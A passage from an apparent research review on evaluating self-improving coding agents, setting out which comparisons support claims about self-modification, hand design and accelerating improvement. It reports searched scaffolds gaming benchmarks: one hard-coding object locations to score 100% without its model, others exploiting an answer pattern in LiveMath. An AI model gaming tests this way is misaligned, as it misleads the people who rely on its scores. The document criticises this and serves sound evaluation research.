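The second step is the cheapest version that involves real tuning. For SWE-bench Verified, it would take 600 attempts to test the ten variants and 440 to run the best one on the remaining tasks. At the mini-SWE-agent prices given earlier, that would cost about $37 with GPT-5-mini, $280 with GPT-5 and $1,340 with Claude Opus 5.

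Testing ten variants on 60 tasks can't detect small improvements, because each score has a standard error of about 6 points. It can reveal a serious mismatch between an agent and a model, such as the hand-designed agent that scored 15.6% with one model and over 70% with three others. If none of the ten variants helps, a longer search might still find one that does, so researchers should report how many they tried.

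## Which comparison supports which claim

A paper that reports a rise from 20% to 50% may claim that the loop works, that self-modification caused the rise, or that the final agent is better than any agent people have designed. Each claim needs a different comparison, and most studies so far include the right comparison for only one or two of them.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main cases from earlier sections and adds Polyglot results for DGM-Hyperagents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces its edits. Part of that procedure was fixed in the original system.

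| System and test | Model | Start | Final | Strong hand-designed agent, same model | Did anyone tune it? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | OpenHands, 51.0% | No | 200 |
| SICA, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with o3-mini | 17% | 53% | OpenHands, 53.0% on 500 tasks without SICA's time limit | No | 50 |
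| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | None confirmed | – | 225 |
| DGM-Hyperagents, Polyglot | Same settings as the row above | 8.4% | 26.7% | None | – | 225 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 61.4% | mini-SWE-agent, 59.8% | No | 500 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Lite | GPT-5-mini | 44.0% | 49.0% | SWE-agent, 47.6% | No | 300 |
| ELITE, SWE-bench Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 85.6% | None | – | 60 |
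| Live-SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | mini-SWE-agent, 70.6% (the start) | No | 500 |
| Scaffold edited by Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.0% | 69.1% | mini-SWE-agent, 61.0% (the start) | No | 500 |
| Scaffold edited during play, ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 | VISTA with its memory updates, 59.3 | No | 25 games |

All of these systems keep the model's weights fixed, and nobody tuned the hand-designed agent in any of the comparisons. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine all ended within 2 points of a hand-designed agent, although their gains ranged from 5 to 36 points. The three systems in the last rows, which started from all or most of a hand-designed agent, had larger leads of 5 to 18 points.

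On Polyglot, DGM-Hyperagents improved by 18.3 points, from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine improved by 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. DGM-Hyperagents had the larger gain only because it started 5.8 points lower, and its final agent still scored 4 points below the original's.

### Six claims and what each one needs

| Claim | Necessary comparison | Result that would refute it | Closest case |
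|---|---|---|---|
| The loop can raise a score | Starting and final agents on held-out tasks | No gain on those tasks | Darwin Gödel Machine: its SWE-bench agent raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9% |
| Self-modification adds something beyond a fixed modifier | Several searches of each kind, with the same start and budget | Searches with a fixed modifier do as well | DGM-Hyperagents: five searches of each kind |
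| The result matches hand design | A strong hand-designed agent with the same model, tasks and limits, and a margin chosen in advance | The self-improved agent is worse by more than the margin | Huxley-Gödel Machine against SWE-agent |
| The result surpasses hand design | The strongest hand-designed agents for that model, after equal tuning | A tuned agent does as well or better | Edited VISTA scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, though nobody tuned the original |
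| The result advances the state of the art | The best existing system with any model, under the same rules | An existing system scores higher | Live-SWE-agent: 77.4% in the month when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% |
| Improvement makes later improvement easier | Early and late modifiers working on the same new agent for the same number of rounds | The late modifier produces no larger gain | DGM-Hyperagents: transfer to grading mathematics |

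### Raising a score

A weak starting agent is enough to test whether the loop can raise a score, because that claim doesn't depend on whether people had already fixed the same faults elsewhere.

*Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains in all nine combinations of model and test, both on the tasks used to develop the edits and on a second set. The model, tools and budget stayed the same. The largest gain was from 44.4% to 85.0%, on a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps. But the search seems to have accepted an edit only if neither set's score fell. If so, the second set helped to choose the agent and was not strictly held out.

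A higher score can also mean very little. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, applied three scaffold searches to 25 combinations of search, model and test, and found significant gains on the search tasks in 21 of them. They split each gain into three parts:

- extra computing = starting agent with the final agent's budget − starting agent
- overfitting = final agent − final agent without its shortcuts
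- remainder = final agent without its shortcuts − starting agent with the final agent's budget

A small Qwen model gained 27.1 points on SWE-bench Verified tasks. About 6 points came from extra computing and 6 from shortcuts, which leaves 15 that may reflect a better scaffold. Across the 21 gains, overfitting accounted for 54% on average and extra computing for 14%. In an extreme case, a scaffold for simulated household tasks reached 100% on the search tasks without calling its language model. Its code contained fixed rules about where objects usually are.

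Coding results looked better. In the five SWE-bench combinations with significant gains, the remainder was 54% to 100% of the gain. But in two of those five, the final agent did worse than the starting agent on held-out tasks, so the remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement.

Part of an agent's improvement can also come from people. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that revised its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard unproductive rules. A paper should therefore state what people did while the self-improvement loop was running.

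### Gaining from self-modification

To find out whether self-modification helps, researchers need two searches that differ only in which agent writes the edits. In one search, each new agent writes them, and in the other, the starting agent always does. The searches must otherwise match because a claim that one system is better is ambiguous until readers know which component changed (Akhbari, 2026, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*).

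This comparison can use a weak starting agent if both searches start from it, because it lowers both equally at the beginning. But a fixed modifier that is poor at editing at the start never improves, which was a problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation. That ablation also cost less than half as much as the full search, although both ran for the same number of rounds.

The best evidence so far comes from DGM-Hyperagents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared a version with self-modification to one with a fixed modifier. They ran each version five times for 100 rounds and tested the final agents on held-out tasks. One task was to design reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The median score on this task was 0.372 with self-modification and 0.213 with the fixed modifier, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

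On predicting which research papers a conference would accept, the medians were 0.710 and 0.0. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and most of the fixed-modifier searches apparently never corrected this. The robot task is better evidence, despite the smaller gap, because its starting agent sometimes produced a working answer.

The difference was significant on both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers used a signed-rank test on five pairs of runs. With so few pairs, p can fall below 0.05 only if the test is one-sided and the full system wins every pair, so losing one pair by chance would have made the result non-significant.

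### Matching and surpassing hand design

The next comparison is between the final agent and a hand-designed one, and it doesn't use the starting score. To support a claim that the two match, researchers first choose the largest shortfall they would still call a match, such as 5 points. With that limit, the claim holds if no value within two standard errors of the measured difference puts the final agent more than 5 points behind.

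Small tests can rarely show that a self-improved agent is as good as a hand-designed one. If two equally good agents get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.2/n), where n is the number of tasks. Ruling out a 5-point shortfall therefore takes about 320 tasks, and ruling out a 3-point one takes almost 900. SICA's 50 tasks would be far too few even if its paper had included a hand-designed agent for comparison.

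The choice of hand-designed agent matters as much as the number of tasks. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports matching Codex, which had come first in a public comparison of nine scaffolds under the same settings. The highest of nine scores is probably a little too high by chance, so it is harder to match than the score of one agent chosen for convenience.

To support a claim that an agent surpassed hand design, a paper must show a clear lead over the strongest agents available for the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues said they moved from a minimal starting agent to well-engineered ones to rule out "merely recovering design choices that are already standard practice". On ARC-AGI-3, the edited scaffold led the complete VISTA agent by 18.2 points. That is about three times the standard error, which is about 6 points based on the differences across the 25 games.

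In another experiment, Claude Code and Codex had 12 hours for each of five strategy and simulation games. The agent could revise only its solution in one version, and both its solution and its scaffold in the other.

| Model and starting scaffold | Average with a fixed scaffold | Average with an editable scaffold | Difference | Standard error across games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 48.3 | 54.7 | +6.4 | 3.2 |
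| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 45.9 | 49.8 | +3.9 | 2.8 |

This is a demanding comparison because both starting scaffolds are commercial products and both versions had the same amount of time. The Claude result is fairly good evidence that the agent improved on human design, and the Codex result is weaker evidence. However, each agent adapted its scaffold to one game at a time, so the experiments don't show that either would produce a better general-purpose scaffold.

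### Advancing the state of the art

The comparison for this claim includes every existing system, whatever model it uses, so the claim is separate from the question of whether the search improved on human design.

On ARC-AGI-3, the search produced an edited scaffold that beat VISTA, a hand-designed agent, when both used the same model. This did not set a record, because VISTA's developers had reported perfect scores on the same 25 games with Claude Opus 5. Conversely, a team could set a record without any search by putting the newest model into mini-SWE-agent.

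### Making later improvement easier

Some researchers hope that self-improvement will accelerate, because each better agent will be better at producing the next one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. Rising scores can't confirm this, because the best score so far can never go down and will usually rise for a while even if the agent making the modifications never changes. When Zhang and colleagues kept that agent fixed, the score still rose from 20.0% to 39.0%.

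Skill at tasks and skill at modifying agents may also be quite separate. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tested seven models on three benchmarks and found that edits by strong and weak models led to similar gains. Even the small Qwen3.5-9B produced edits about as useful as those of Claude Opus 4.6. The harness-policy study described earlier found a larger difference: edits by Claude Opus 4.8 led to almost twice the gain on SWE-bench Verified as the smaller model's own edits. Because the evidence is mixed, researchers have to measure skill at modifying agents directly.

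Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure for this:

improvement@k = held-out score of the best agent after k rounds − score of the agent at the start

The modifier stays frozen during these rounds. If two modifiers work on the same agent with the same k, the difference between their results reflects how well each one modifies agents. This is close to how Akhbari defines quality in recursive self-improvement, as how much better a successor is at producing its own successor.

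The researchers took hyperagents from searches on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each hyperagent has one part that does tasks and another that modifies agents, so the researchers could transfer either part separately. The table gives the median improvement after 50 rounds.

| Modifier | Agent to improve | Improvement@50 | 95% interval |
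|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred modifier. It had acquired a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track scores across rounds, which are useful for improving many kinds of agent. The researchers had also adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine to the two original tasks, but its modifiers produced no median improvement on the new task.

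This is the most direct evidence in any of the studies that a search can produce a better modifier, but here too the starting agent was weak. The original grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.620 came from fixing the format. The advantage also nearly disappeared in longer searches where the modifier could keep changing. After 200 rounds, searches that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began with the original reached 0.610, and the difference was not significant.

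The transferred modifier may therefore save time without producing a better final agent. A harder test would start with ProofAutoGrader, a hand-designed grader with no formatting fault. A search with a transferred modifier raised ProofAutoGrader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. A matching search with the original modifier would show how much the transfer contributed.

To test for acceleration, researchers would also need modifiers from several stages of one search. If modifiers from rounds 0, 40 and 80 raised the same new agent's score by 5, 8 and 12 points, improvement would have become easier as the search went on. Comparing the original modifier with a single better one can't show that the process continues. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

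### One invented study

Suppose a team runs five self-modifying searches and five searches with a fixed modifier. All ten start with the same weak agent, which solves 30% of 400 held-out tasks. The self-modifying searches end at 52% on average and the others at 46%, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each group. The team picks one self-modified agent by its score on development tasks, and this agent also solves 52% of the held-out tasks.

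A hand-designed agent that uses the same model as the self-modified agent solves 51% of the tasks as downloaded and 56% after equal tuning. Each version's results differ from the self-modified agent's on a fifth of the tasks. The best published system, which uses a newer model, solves 78%.

Finally, the team has an original and an evolved modifier try to improve the same unfamiliar agent, in five runs each. The original modifier's average gain is 8 points and the evolved modifier's is 10, both with a standard deviation of 4 points.

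| Claim | Difference in points | Standard error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop can raise a score | 52 − 30 = +22 | 3.4 | Supported |
| Self-modification adds something beyond a fixed modifier | 52 − 46 = +6 | 1.9 | Supported for this start |
| The agent matches hand design, within 5 points | 52 − 51 = +1 | 2.2 | Supported for the untuned agent |
| The agent matches a tuned hand-designed agent, within 5 points | 52 − 56 = −4 | 2.2 | Undecided |
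| The agent surpasses hand design | 52 − 56 = −4 | 2.2 | Not supported |
| The agent advances the state of the art | 52 − 78 = −26 | 3.2 | Refuted |
| Improvement makes later improvement easier | 10 − 8 = +2 | 2.5 | Undecided |

The difference between the self-modified agent and the untuned hand-designed agent, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from −3.5 to +5.5 points, which excludes a shortfall of 5 points. Against the tuned agent, the range is −8.5 to +0.5, so the self-modified agent could be slightly or much worse and is very unlikely to be clearly better. The search is the same in both comparisons, but once the hand-designed agent is tuned, it is unclear whether the self-modified agent matches it.

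The modifier test has too few runs. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the team would need about 32 runs per modifier for a 2-point difference to reach two standard errors. That many full searches on SWE-bench would cost too much, so a test of modifying skill needs cheap tasks and short searches.

The team could truthfully report a 22-point gain and a benefit from self-modification. It could also say that its agent matches a popular hand-designed one, if it states that nobody had tuned the hand-designed agent. If it left out the tuned comparison, readers would not know that tuning adds 5 points to the popular agent's score.

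### How much a paper should report

Researchers could reasonably disagree about the minimum comparison. A strict rule would require comparing against every strong open agent, run with the same model. The argument for it is that authors otherwise choose their own baselines, and that choice can determine the result.

A looser rule would let a study of mechanism omit comparisons with leaderboard agents. A controlled comparison between two searches is a better test of whether an archive helps or whether agents can edit themselves, because leaderboard agents differ in many ways at once. A simple starting agent may also leave the search more freedom. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept their initial hyperagent simple partly to avoid narrowing the range of possible improvements too early.

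Following the strict rule quickly becomes expensive. By one count, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 82 open-source entries, although some use the same scaffold with a different model. If each run cost as much as mini-SWE-agent's, running every entry once would cost about $1,500 with GPT-5-mini and $53,000 with Claude Opus 5. Setting up the entries would probably take even more effort.

The recommendations cited here don't require comparison with every competing system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ask for simple baselines with matched budgets and for tests on held-out tasks. Ding and colleagues also ask researchers to measure overfitting, account for extra computing and state cost limits. Akhbari asks researchers to state which part of the system changed in an ablation.

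The looser rule is right about the main experiment, but it shouldn't exclude every outside score, because running a hand-designed agent once takes little compute compared with a search. A reasonable minimum for any paper is therefore one strong hand-designed agent using the same model, even if the paper claims only that the loop works. A paper that claims to surpass hand design should include the two or three best hand-designed agents for that model and tune at least the best one.

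The minimum should also include held-out tasks. In *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues asked coding agents to build new agents from written requirements, with two example cases for each. The new agents that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples averaged only 9.9 on held-out cases.

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark as the search tasks can share its faults. Ding and colleagues found such a fault in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always the right answer. All three searches learned to choose it. On the held-out questions, one small model with its new scaffold correctly answered all 53 that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% would have looked like a successful held-out test, so authors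 should also test the final agent on a benchmark from a different source.
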